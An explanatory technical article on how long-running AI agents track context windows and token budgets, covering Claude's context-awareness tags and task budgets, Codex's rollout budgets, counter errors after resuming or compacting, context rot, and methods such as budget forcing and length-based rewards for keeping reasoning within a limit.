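# How long-running AI agents keep track of their context windows and token budgets

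## Tokens, context windows and budgets: what a long-running agent has to keep track of

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human input between steps. Some agents run for hours. A long run uses up two limited resources, the amount of text the model can take into account at once and the amount its user is willing to pay for. An agent that misjudges these limits can run out of room in the middle of a job, or finish early and badly with most of its room unused. Its builder therefore has to decide how the agent will get information about its limits and what it should do as it nears them. A more theoretical question is whether a model that paces its work well has some knowledge of itself or is only reading a number that a program shows it.

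The unit for nearly all of this is the *token*, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Models read and write in tokens, and companies bill by them. Software turns text into tokens before the model processes it, each token being an integer that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary, and turns the model's output back into text afterwards, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). For a sense of scale, Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. (Anthropic makes the Claude models.)

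### The agent loop and the context window

Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the company's coding agent, Codex. Its model works in a loop with a *harness*, the program that runs the model's tools, sends it the results and manages its history.

1. The harness puts together a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
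2. The model either answers the user or asks for a tool call, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model asked for a tool call, the harness runs it and appends both the request and the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, and the loop returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the model responds without calling a tool. Codex resends the whole history with each request because the model can use only what is in that request's prompt. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single user message, and the prompt grows with each one.

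The *context window* limits that growth. It is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, including what it is writing. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in the request counts towards it (standing instructions, tool definitions, messages, tool results, images), as do the model's output and written reasoning. On most recent Claude models, reasoning from earlier steps stays in the history and still counts. Most current Claude models have a window of 1 million tokens, and older ones have 200,000. OpenAI's specifications page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for one of the company's leading models, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

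Anthropic's API, through which a harness sends requests to the model, rejects any prompt longer than the context window. If the prompt fits but the model fills the window while writing, the output stops and the API returns a code that gives the reason.

### A worked example

Take an agent with a window of 200,000 tokens and 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions. Each step, meaning one round of reasoning, a tool call and its result, adds 6,000 tokens. After *n* steps the history holds

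$$10{,}000 + 6{,}000\,n$$

tokens. After 31 steps that makes 196,000. The remaining 4,000 tokens are too few for another step, so the window is in effect full, unless the harness shortens the history, for instance by *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts with a summary.

If the agent has to end with a 6,000-token written report, it has to stop working slightly before that. It must start the report after step 30, when 10,000 tokens are left, because too few would remain after step 31.

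The harness resends the history at every step, so the total input billed is much larger than the history itself. The first request carries 10,000 tokens and the thirty-first carries 190,000, which adds up to 3.1 million tokens of input for a history that never exceeds 196,000. Bolin likewise notes that the data Codex sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. Prompt caching lowers the cost by letting the provider reuse its computation on the unchanged part of the prompt, though cached text still takes up its full space in the window. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At those rates, the input for all 31 requests would cost about $25 without caching and about $2 with it, excluding output and any charge for writing to the cache.

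### Limits that are easy to confuse

The context window is one of several limits that can apply to the same run, and "budget" can refer to more than one of them. Anthropic uses "token budget" for the space left in the window of certain models and "task budget" for a setting unrelated to the window's size.

| Limit | What it counts | Over what span | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | All text the model reads and writes | One request | The API rejects the prompt or cuts off the output |
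| Response cap | Tokens the model writes, reasoning included | One request | The API cuts off the output |
| Reasoning allowance | Tokens of written reasoning | One response | Varies: some are hard stops, others only guidance |
| Task budget | New tokens in a whole task | Many requests | Nothing stops the agent; the model should wrap up |
| Cap on steps or tool calls | Rounds of the loop | A whole run | The harness ends the run |
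| Cap on money or time | Cost, or time spent working | A session | The harness ends the run |

According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows*, the tokens a developer sets aside for reasoning count toward the response cap. If a model with a 64,000-token cap uses 60,000 tokens for reasoning, it has 4,000 left for its answer. Newer Claude models determine how much to reason on each request. Developers steer them with an "effort" setting, which controls how thoroughly the model reasons at each step and is not a number of tokens.

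A *task budget* is an advisory token allowance for a whole task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes it as a soft hint that the model may exceed to finish something that would be worse to interrupt. Unlike the bill, the budget counts only what the model generates and the tool results it has not processed before. The example agent would therefore use about 186,000 tokens of its task budget over 31 steps, while its harness sends 3.1 million. A developer who bases the budget on input volume will set it far too high.

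The harness usually enforces limits in other units. For example, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped their search agents after 100 rounds in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*. Docker's agent runtime limits the cost and working time of each session, but it keeps the counters in memory, so restarting the server resets them to zero even if the old conversation resumes. Costs can also rise faster than the token count towards the end of a run. For any GPT-6 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and charges one and a half times as much for output.

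### What is left and what the task still needs

An agent's *remaining allowance* is the number of tokens it may still use before it reaches the limit that applies. Its *remaining cost* is the number it will still need to finish its task. Some papers call the remaining cost the "remaining budget", which is confusing because that could also mean the remaining allowance.

After 20 steps, the example agent has used 130,000 tokens and has 70,000 left in its allowance. If the task needs eight more steps and the 6,000-token report, it will take another 54,000 tokens, and the agent can carry on as it is. If it needs fifteen more steps and the report, it will take another 96,000, and the agent should already be cutting scope or making room. A harness can calculate the remaining allowance by subtraction, but someone or something has to estimate how many tokens an unfinished task still needs. To choose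 a task budget, Anthropic recommends running a representative sample of tasks without one, recording how many tokens each task uses, and starting with a figure that covers 99% of them.

### Context rot

Both quantities count every token in the window equally, but many models become less accurate and recall less as their context grows. This decline is called *context rot*. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, credits the name to a July 2025 report from Chroma, a database company, which tested 18 leading models of the time. In *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models must learn something new from the text they are given, most models solved roughly 25–35% of tasks when that text was under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% when it was over 32,000. Some of that drop must come from the tasks themselves, since a longer text holds more to learn.

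Liu separated length from content, with five small open models. Each prompt hid one fact, such as a secret code belonging to "the river", and Liu varied what surrounded it. On one of the models, 32,000 tokens of neutral filler cost almost nothing, and accuracy stayed at 0.96 or above. Filling the same space with statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, brought accuracy down to between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The proposed mechanism is the way a model divides its attention. Every token in the prompt gets a score, and the hidden fact receives this fraction of the total attention:

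$$\text{share} = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + e^{t_1} + e^{t_2} + \dots + e^{t_k}}$$

Here $r$ is the score of the hidden fact, and $t_1$ to $t_k$ are the scores of everything else in the prompt. Thousands of irrelevant tokens with low scores barely change the denominator, while a few near-copies of the evidence can halve the share. This is a problem for agents, whose histories tend to fill up with old versions of files and outdated test results. However, the result covers only one artificial retrieval task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. In a separate test of general knowledge, extra length alone, in the form of plain whitespace, did hurt one of the models.

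Irrelevant text can also change how a model works through a problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare in front of olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B cut its reasoning from an average of 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. A related model made most of its cut after reaching a first candidate answer, when it would normally double-check. Shorter reasoning did not always lower accuracy this much. On a set of science questions, Gemini 3 Flash cut its reasoning by 74%, the largest cut they measured, and its accuracy fell by less than one point.

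Xia and colleagues found something similar in agents doing real searches. They ran four large open models with windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As the histories grew, more runs ended with the model giving up or offering a wrong answer that it described as uncertain. On the hardest of the three benchmarks, GLM-4.7 averaged 28 tool calls per run, and 58% of its runs ended this way. None ended because the window was full or the 100 rounds had run out. Part of the increase arises because difficult questions lead to longer runs, but these endings were also common among failed attempts at questions the same model usually got right. Telling the model to keep searching barely changed the rate, from 58.2% to 57.8%.

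The newest models do better, at least at retrieval. OpenAI's launch announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on a test that hides eight similar passages in a long text and asks for one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on texts of up to a million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. Liu found competing passages especially damaging, so it is fair to call this real progress. But we can't tell from retrieval scores whether it carries over to an agent whose context contains thirty failed searches. A builder should still measure the length at which a given model starts to get worse at the task in question, and treat that length as a separate limit.

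### Why a model has no gauge

A language model needs help counting its own tokens because it takes in a sequence of tokens and produces probabilities for the next one, and no part of that process displays a running total. Anthropic's API returns the total with every response in a `usage` field, but that field goes to the developer's program, and the model gets the figure only if someone writes it into the prompt. Codex, as Bolin described it in January 2026, opened each conversation by giving the model its working directory and the type of command line in use, and he lists no token count with them. Models of this kind do process information about each token's position in the sequence, so a network could in principle learn to estimate from position how much it has read. But position doesn't tell the model its context limit or the token budget a user has set.

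That leaves three ways for a model to get the information. The most direct is for the harness or the API to supply it, usually as a *countdown*, a figure for the remaining allowance that the software updates as the agent works. Anthropic's API inserts a countdown for some Claude models, including Sonnet 5. For others, including Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, it does so only if the developer sets a task budget.

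A model can also roughly estimate how many tokens it has used from the text in its context, without being given a number. If the context contains twenty long tool results, for example, the model has used a good deal of the window. But it can't infer how many tokens it is allowed to use this way.

Or the model may have learned typical limits in training, from documents about language models or from practice runs that always stopped at a certain length. These learned limits can easily be wrong. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends in April 2026 and OpenAI announced the model in September, so the data can't include the published size of its window unless OpenAI added it later. The limit also depends on where the model runs. Fable 5 has a window of 1 million tokens through Anthropic's API and 500,000 in its chat application.

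Developers can train for this deliberately in two main ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on examples of good behaviour, such as records of agents that checked a countdown and wrote their report in time, so that the model becomes more likely to behave the same way. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A score that drops whenever an attempt runs over its limit would push the model towards staying within it, by whatever means it finds.

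### Stating a limit and acting on it

*Declarative self-knowledge* consists of facts about itself that a model can state when asked, such as that its context window is 200,000 tokens. *Action-guiding self-knowledge* is information about itself that changes what a model does during a task. For example, Anthropic's account of task budgets describes a model that receives a countdown and, as the number falls, paces its work and moves towards summarizing its findings so that the run does not end in the middle of an action.

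A model can have either without the other. The example agent might correctly state the size of its window at any point in the run and still begin a 6,000-token report with 4,000 tokens left. Another model might wrap up at the right moment every time, because reinforcement learning rewarded runs that did, but give a wrong figure when asked how much room it has.

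## Telling a model how much room it has left

A model needs some information about a limit to pace its work against it, and software has supplied that information since at least 2023. That year, researchers at Berkeley published MemGPT, a system that moves text between a model's context window and outside storage. When the prompt had filled a set share of the window, for example 70%, MemGPT inserted a "memory pressure" warning, which gave the model a chance to save anything important. If the window then filled, MemGPT replaced older messages with a summary. The model got only this one warning, with no running count before it.

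Newer agent software usually tells the model how many tokens it has left. Anthropic's and OpenAI's features differ in which limit they count towards, how often they update the figure and what happens when it reaches zero. Developers need to know these details because a wrong count can make an agent stop early or exceed its budget.

### Claude's context-awareness tags

Anthropic calls a model's tracking of its remaining context window *context awareness*. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that this relies on two pieces of text, which the API inserts automatically without developers having to switch anything on. The first is a tag in the standing instructions of every request, giving the total window size, such as 200000 tokens. The second is a line after each tool call, such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining".

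For the example agent, the line after step 20 would read 130000/200000, with 70000 remaining. These figures go out of date between tool calls. If the model reasons for 15,000 tokens after seeing that line, the remaining count in its context will be 15,000 too high by the time it acts.

The June page lists Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as the Claude models that get these tags. According to the page, newer models don't get them, but developers can instead set a task budget on Fable 5, Mythos 5, and Opus 4.7 and later. Sonnet 5 gets the tags and Opus 4.7 doesn't, so developers can't rely on version numbers to tell which models get them. Opus 4.6 is on neither list, so a harness that uses it has to supply its own count.

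This scheme only partly covers the models of autumn 2026. Opus 5.5 falls under "Opus 4.7 and later", and a newer version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* uses that model in its sample request. It is unclear from the June list whether Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 get the tags, because earlier models in both lines had them but "newer models" in general did not. A developer can test this by asking the model, after a few tool calls, for the latest usage figure in its context and comparing the answer with the `usage` field that the API returns. Several close matches in a row would be unlikely if the model were guessing.

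A task budget doesn't fully replace the tags, because it tracks a different limit. Suppose a developer gives an agent a budget of 3 million tokens on a model with a 1-million-token window. When the window is nearly full, the countdown will still show about 2 million tokens left. After compaction the window has plenty of room again, but the countdown should continue from where it was. If an agent on one of these models needs a figure for how full its window is, its harness has to provide it separately.

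### How a task budget works

A developer sets a task budget by adding a token total to the request. The API returns an error if the total is below 20,000. As of June 2026, the feature was in beta and worked only for developers who called the API directly. Anthropic did not support it in Cowork or in its coding agent, Claude Code.

Only new tokens, including reasoning tokens, count towards the budget. The API inserts a countdown into the model's context and updates it as the run proceeds, but never returns it to the developer. A developer whose agent keeps finishing too soon therefore has to reconstruct the countdown the model was given from the run's token counts. Codex does show users their remaining context by default, in the status line at the bottom of the screen, according to OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration.

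Because a task budget is only a hint, Anthropic recommends combining it with a response cap, which the API enforces. The two settings are independent. The documentation's sample request sets a budget of 64,000 tokens for the whole task and a cap of 128,000 for each response, so a single response could use twice the task's budget before the API cut it off. The cap also applies to each request separately, so neither setting puts a hard limit on the total. A developer who needs one has to have the harness count the tokens and end the run.

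The effort setting applies to each step and the budget to the whole task, but they affect each other. Models that control how much they reason do less of it as the budget runs down. This may be a poor way to divide the effort if the agent checks its results in the last steps.

Anthropic recommends starting with a budget that would cover 99% of tasks, based on their token use without a budget, and then trying higher and lower values. Almost every task fits within that first budget, so any change in the agent's behaviour probably comes from the countdown rather than from a shortage of tokens. If the starting budget is very low, the model may refuse a task that clearly won't fit, or drastically shrink it.

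Developers can easily undercount the tokens an agent uses. The sample code in the documentation adds up only the output tokens the API reports, with a comment reminding developers to add the tool results. If 4,000 of the example agent's 6,000 tokens per step are tool results, a developer who overlooks the comment will record a third of the true usage and set the budget far too small.

### The arithmetic of the countdown

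Anthropic works through a short run with a budget of 100,000 tokens, in which the model looks for security problems in a code repository.

1. The model reasons and calls a tool, generating 5,000 tokens. The countdown falls to about 95,000.
2. The harness returns a tool result of 2,800 tokens, and the model generates another 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a second tool call. That makes 6,800 new tokens and leaves 88,200.
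3. The second tool result takes 1,200 tokens and the final report 6,000. That makes 7,200 and leaves 81,000.

The three requests contain about 20, 7,800 and 13,000 tokens, but most of that is earlier text sent again, which doesn't count toward the budget a second time. The run has used 19,000 tokens of its budget, 15,000 for the model's output and 4,000 for tool results.

The request has an optional field, `remaining`, in which a developer can state how much of the budget is left. It seems natural to lower this figure after every step, but a harness that resends the full history should leave the field out. The API already takes account of what the model has processed in the current run, and Anthropic warns that a client that also lowers `remaining` will make the countdown fall too fast. The simplest reading of the warning is that the API subtracts the tokens in the resent history from a figure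 that the client has already reduced by the same amount. The same run would then go like this:

| Step | New tokens | Correct countdown | Countdown if the client also subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6,800 | 88,200 | 83,200 |
| 3 | 7,200 | 81,000 | 69,200 |

For example, the client sends 88,200 before step 3. The API subtracts the 11,800 tokens from the first two steps a second time, leaving 76,400, and step 3 reduces that to 69,200.

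In a short run this hardly matters, but the error grows with each step. For an agent with budget $B$ that uses $s$ new tokens per step, the countdown after $n$ steps is

$$B - sn \quad \text{(correct)}, \qquad B - sn - s(n-1) \quad \text{(counted twice)}.$$

If the example agent had a budget of 186,000 tokens, enough for all 31 steps, double counting would bring its countdown to zero after step 16, when it had used only 96,000. To an observer, the model would seem to give up halfway through its work.

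After compaction, the client should do the opposite and send `remaining`. Once the harness has replaced the earlier history with a summary, the API has no record of the tokens the agent used before that, so without `remaining` the countdown restarts from the full budget. Suppose the example agent compacts its history after step 20, having used 120,000 of its 186,000 tokens. The client should send 66,000. Otherwise the countdown restarts at 186,000, and the model could use 306,000 tokens in total without exceeding any count it receives.

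The client should therefore keep sending 66,000 until the next compaction. Lowering the number at every step would bring back the double counting, and leaving it out would restore the full budget. A developer can check for both mistakes by logging the value of `remaining` in each request during a test run that compacts once.

### A budget shared by several agents in Codex

OpenAI has developed a similar feature for Codex, called a rollout budget. A "rollout" is a session plus any helper agents it starts. OpenAI's sample configuration lists the feature as under development and off by default. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on an independent blog about Codex, explains how it worked in an August 2026 test release.

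All the agents in a Codex session share one token budget. Whenever an agent completes a response, Codex subtracts the tokens it used. Codex tells the model how many tokens are left with its first request and again each time the remaining budget crosses one of several thresholds, in a message such as "You have weighted 16384 tokens left in the shared session token budget." If the budget crosses several thresholds between two requests, Codex sends one message with the latest number. After compaction, the message comes after the summary.

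Codex counts weighted tokens, meaning that different kinds of tokens can count at different rates. One weight applies to the model's output and another to input that the provider cannot read from its cache. Vaughan gives default weights of 1.0 for output and 0.1 for uncached input, which bring the count closer to the actual cost. OpenAI's sample configuration sets both to 1.0. The two sources also differ on how to set reminders, because one uses a list of thresholds and the other uses a fixed interval. Developers should set the weights explicitly and check which options their version accepts.

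The weight can greatly change the length of a run. Suppose the example agent outputs 2,000 tokens and receives a 4,000-token tool result in each step, and the cache covers everything the provider has already processed. With a budget of 100,000 and both weights at 1.0, the agent runs out of budget during its 16th response. If uncached input counts at 0.1 instead, the agent has used only 75,000 after its 31st response, when its context window is full.

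A cache miss can also use up the budget without any new work. After ten steps, the agent's history is 70,000 tokens long. Its next request would normally add only the newest tool result to the count. But if the cached copy of the history has expired, all 70,000 tokens count as uncached input at a weight of 1.0, and the budget has only 34,000 tokens left.

Unlike a task budget, this limit ends the run. Codex lets each agent finish the response it is writing and then aborts its turn, so the total can exceed the limit by as much as one response per agent. Vaughan calls this a clean stop, although it may leave the agent's task unfinished.

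Thresholds should suit the size of the agent's steps, with the last one high enough to leave room for the final report and at least one more step. Vaughan's sample settings put them at 65,536, 32,768, 16,384 and so on down to 512. With both weights at 1.0, the example agent would get reminders with 64,000, 28,000, 16,000 and 4,000 tokens left. It passes two thresholds at once on the way to 4,000 and runs out before it can get the reminders for 2,048, 1,024 and 512. It still has room for its 6,000-token report at 16,000 but not at 4,000, although Codex would let the response finish if the model started writing immediately. If it makes one more tool call instead, the run ends with no report.

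When several agents share a token budget, the remaining total is harder for each agent to use. An agent told that 28,000 tokens are left doesn't know how many the others are about to spend. If five agents each use 6,000 tokens per step, a single round takes 30,000, which is more than the budget has left.

### Letting the model open a new window

In September 2026 OpenAI added an experimental mode to Codex that manages the context window rather than the cost of a session. Vaughan writes in *Codex CLI v0.153.0* that the model gets a figure for its remaining capacity with each call, Codex keeps notes on what has happened so far, and a tool named `new_context` lets the model start a fresh window. The model can now decide when to shorten the history, which previously only Codex or its user could do. It might do this when it has finished one part of a job and no longer needs the details.

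Accounts differ on what happens to the old text. According to Vaughan, `new_context` discards the history without summarizing it. But OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra says that the model can keep notes across windows and search earlier windows, even for details missing from its notes. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, also describes the new window as continuing from saved notes and history. OpenAI is the better authority on its own product, so the old text probably leaves the window but stays in storage. OpenAI was still changing the "history and notes" tools in November, according to the release notes for version 0.170.0 in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

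The mode was off by default at first, and OpenAI said in its announcement that it would become the default for Astra within weeks. According to Vaughan, the user also needs a Plus, Pro or Pro Lite subscription and has to use OpenAI's own Codex service, and sessions that log in with an API key don't qualify. If a session fails any of these conditions, Codex ignores the setting without an error, so a developer could turn the mode on and still be running ordinary compaction.

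With a tool like this, a low figure can call for two different reactions. An agent whose window is nearly full should make sure its notes are complete and open a new window. If the budget for the whole session is nearly used up, the agent should write its report, since a new window won't give it any more tokens. A harness that shows both figures should label them clearly, because "16,384 tokens left" could refer to either. Codex's reminder about the "shared session token budget" does this reasonably well.

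### Errors in the counter

A model that responds perfectly to its countdown will still behave badly if the number is wrong. Stopping and resuming a session is a common cause of this error. In the August version of Codex's rollout budget, a resumed session started with a full budget, however much it had already used. An agent that stopped after using 90,000 of its 100,000 tokens would be told on resuming that it had 100,000 left, and could use 190,000 in total. Docker's agent runtime has the same problem when its server restarts. In both cases the harness keeps the conversation but loses the running total, so the model's context may contain a long history alongside a token figure that fits a new session.

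Vaughan lists two more gaps in that version. If a user undid a turn after a reminder, Codex did not repeat the reminder when the total next passed the same threshold. Some older compaction methods also didn't count towards the budget, even though summarizing a long history uses tokens like any other request.

OpenAI later fixed other errors in the count that Codex uses to decide when to compact. Before version 0.166.0, released on October 29, 2026, Codex could lose track of reasoning tokens when a user resumed a session or branched off a copy, and then compact too early. Version 0.167.0, released a week later, corrected the count for output from failed responses and for responses that arrived without usage data. Releasebot's copy of the notes doesn't give the effect of the second error, but uncounted text in the history would make the window look emptier than it is.

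A harness can avoid much of this by storing the running total with the conversation and recounting the history after anything unusual, such as a failed request. When a model stops early, a developer should compare the figure in the model's context with the run's actual usage before assuming the model is at fault.

### Choosing what to show, and when

The features above make different choices:

| Feature | What the figure counts | When the model gets it | What happens at the limit |
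|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT's warning | Share of the window in use | Once, near the limit | MemGPT replaces old messages with a summary |
| Claude's context awareness | Tokens left in the window | After each tool call | The API cuts off the output |
| Claude's task budget | New tokens left for the task | Throughout the run | Nothing stops the agent |
| Codex's rollout budget | Weighted tokens left for all agents in the session | At the start and at set thresholds | Codex ends each agent's turn after its current response |
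| Codex's experimental mode | Remaining capacity | With each model call | The model can open a new window |

Developers first have to decide which limit the figure refers to. OpenAI's sample configuration has a window of 128,000 tokens and automatic compaction at 64,000. With those settings, an agent that has used 60,000 tokens is 68,000 away from a full window but only 4,000 away from losing its detailed history. The smaller number is the useful one if the agent needs to save notes before compaction.

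How often to update the figure depends on how the agent works. A line after each step lets the model plan from the beginning, such as by reading three files instead of ten. At roughly 20 tokens a line, 31 updates would fill only about 0.3% of a 200,000-token window. A single warning near the limit adds even less text, but by then the agent may have used most of its allowance on something unimportant. A constant count, however, may distract the model or make it stop too soon, so both approaches are worth testing. Budget Tracker, a research tool that shows search agents how much of their tool budget is left, is one attempt to measure whether such information helps.

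Exact counts are usually more informative than percentages. Ten per cent of a window is 20,000 tokens on one Claude model and 100,000 on another, and a model that has to write a 6,000-token report needs to know whether it will fit. Anthropic's usage line gives the amount used, the total and the remainder, so the model doesn't have to subtract. Codex's weighted count is harder to apply. If uncached input counts at 0.1, a balance of 16,384 is enough for 16,384 tokens of output or ten times as many tokens of new tool results.

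All of these features insert the figure automatically. A harness could instead offer a tool that returns it on request, which would keep unneeded numbers out of the context. But each call would add a round to the agent's loop, and nothing would prompt the model to call the tool when it was running low, so an automatic warning near the limit would still be a sensible backup.

Where the figure appears in the prompt affects the price of every request. When a number near the top changes, the provider has to process everything after it again, which loses much of the saving from prompt caching. Anthropic's tags avoid this by keeping the total in the standing instructions constant and putting the changing figures later, after the tool calls. For task budgets, Anthropic advises setting the value once, because a client that changes `remaining` with each request invalidates any cached text that includes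 it. OpenAI's *code-review-context* (2026), a set of rules for reviewing changes to Codex, similarly allows the history to be added to but not rewritten, and warns against frequent changes that cause cache misses.

At Fable 5.2's prices, the input for the example agent's thirty-first request costs about $1.52 without the cache and about 4 cents with it. Updating a single counter at the top of the prompt would make every step cost close to the uncached price, so the harness should add each new figure at the end and leave the old ones in place.

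## Making a model keep its reasoning within a token budget

An agent may reason for thousands of tokens before it calls its first tool. Anthropic's usage line arrives only after a tool call, so the model gets no update during that time. A cap on the response limits token use, but it can leave the user without an answer. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students in the United States. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, 95% of the attempts ended before the model answered, compared with 7% at 64,000 tokens.

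Some researchers try to get a finished answer within a token limit by adding a sentence to the prompt or intervening while the model writes. Others train the model to control the length of its output, which takes more work but gives more evidence of what a model can learn.

### Stating a budget in the prompt

Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, added a limit to the usual instruction to think step by step. They used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from before the company's models reasoned at length by default. For one question, which asked for the total length of someone's after-work activities, it responded like this:

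| Instruction | Tokens written | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 15 | Wrong |
| Think step by step | 258 | Correct |
| Think step by step in less than 50 tokens | 86 | Correct |
| Think step by step in less than 10 tokens | 157 | Correct |

The model exceeded both limits, and it wrote nearly twice as much under the tighter one. Han and colleagues call this *token elasticity*. They think the model returns to longer reasoning when it can't meet a limit, though the 157 tokens it wrote under the tighter limit were still well below the 258 it wrote without one.

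TALE tries to avoid unrealistic limits by asking the model how many tokens a question needs and then putting that estimate in the prompt. Over six sets of mathematics questions, average output fell from 461 tokens to 149, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. Accuracy fell more on harder material, dropping from 78% to 70% on college-level questions, but it rose slightly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. These results don't measure how often the model kept to its limit.

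Models trained to reason at length respond less to such instructions. When Zavidnyi and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B that it had a reasoning budget, its average output on AIME problems fell only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400, whether the stated budget was 4,000 tokens or 16,000.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. In one version, they tried to teach the model to follow a token limit by stating one in each training prompt, set to the length of the worked reasoning rounded up to a power of two. The model didn't learn to follow the limit, and used between 7,100 and 8,300 tokens whether the prompt allowed 1,024 or 16,384.

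They then tried a coarser unit, the step, roughly a paragraph of reasoning. The model learned to write a countdown, such as "3 steps left", but sometimes continued into "-1 steps left". When a program stopped the countdown at zero, the model wrote longer steps if the limit was lower, averaging 96 tokens per step with a limit of 16 steps and 56 with a limit of 256.

GPT-4o-mini somewhat followed a numeric limit, but these two reasoning models barely did. The step countdown also shows that a model can write down how much it has left and then carry on regardless.

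### Cutting reasoning off or prolonging it

Muennighoff and colleagues got much better control by leaving the count to the program that runs the model. They call this *budget forcing*. Reasoning models write a special marker when they finish reasoning and begin their answer, and the program can interfere with that marker in two ways:

- To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the marker itself when the model reaches the limit, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The model then has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.
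- To lengthen the reasoning, the program blocks the marker when the model is about to write it and adds the word "Wait" instead. The model usually continues by checking its work.

The program can enforce an upper limit exactly. Here is how the model with limits in its prompts did on the 30 AIME problems of 2024, with and without a forced end:

| Limit | Accuracy without forcing | Reasoning tokens with forcing | Accuracy with forcing |
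|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 3.3% |
| 2,048 | 30.0% | 2,048 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 | 33.3% | 4,031 | 33.3% |
| 8,192 | 33.3% | 5,664 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 | 40.0% | 6,330 | 40.0% |

At the 2,048 limit, forcing removed more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning per problem without lowering the score. At the 1,024 limit, the model got only one problem right. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in this table mean little.

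The evidence for lengthening a model's reasoning is weaker. Adding "Wait" raised the main s1 model's score on the same problems from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is 17 correct answers instead of 15. The gains levelled off after six additions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into a loop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that s1 improved with the fourth "Wait" and got worse with the fifth. According to that analysis, nearly all of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from cutting it short at the lower budgets. Scores rose with the budget because the lower limits made the model perform worse than it would with no limit.

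Forcing an answer is still far better than stopping the model without one. Zavidnyi and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3.5-4B, using the same total number of tokens for each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 4.0% when the program stopped it after about 4,100 tokens and 60.3% when the program forced an answer. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%, which accounts for only part of the gain. With 64,000 tokens and no forcing, the model scored 78.3%. On AIME problems, where guessing doesn't help, forcing an answer at about 4,200 tokens raised the score only from 0.6% to 9.4%.

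Budget forcing works even if the model has no information about its limit, so it doesn't show that the model can follow a limit or judge the length of its reasoning. The method also requires control over the text as the model generates it, which developers have when they run an open model themselves.

### Rewarding the right length

Reinforcement learning can make a stated length matter. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, and added an instruction such as "Think for 2000 tokens" to each mathematics problem. They drew the number at random from 100 to 4,000. An answer with $n$ tokens to a prompt asking for $n^*$ earned the reward

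$$r = c - \alpha\,|n^* - n|,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha = 0.0003$. A correct answer of 2,600 tokens to a request for 2,000 therefore earns $1 - 0.0003 \times 600 = 0.82$. A wrong answer of exactly 2,000 tokens earns 0.

A correct answer would have to miss its target by more than 3,333 tokens to score below that wrong one. That can't happen with a target of 2,000, because training limited the whole context to about 4,000 tokens. Length still matters because training compares several answers to the same problem, and when all of them are correct or all are wrong, their scores differ only by the length penalty.

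The formula penalizes an answer that is too short as much as one that is too long. Users often care only about a maximum, so Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version, L1-Max, with the reward

$$r = c \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n^* - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big),$$

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer that exactly meets the limit earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more and a longer one less. With the same $\alpha$ and a target of 2,000, the two versions give these rewards:

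| Answer | Exact length | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,400 tokens | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Correct, 2,600 tokens | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

The second formula has no sharp drop at the limit, so it penalizes small overruns only slightly. A developer who needs a guaranteed maximum still has to enforce it.

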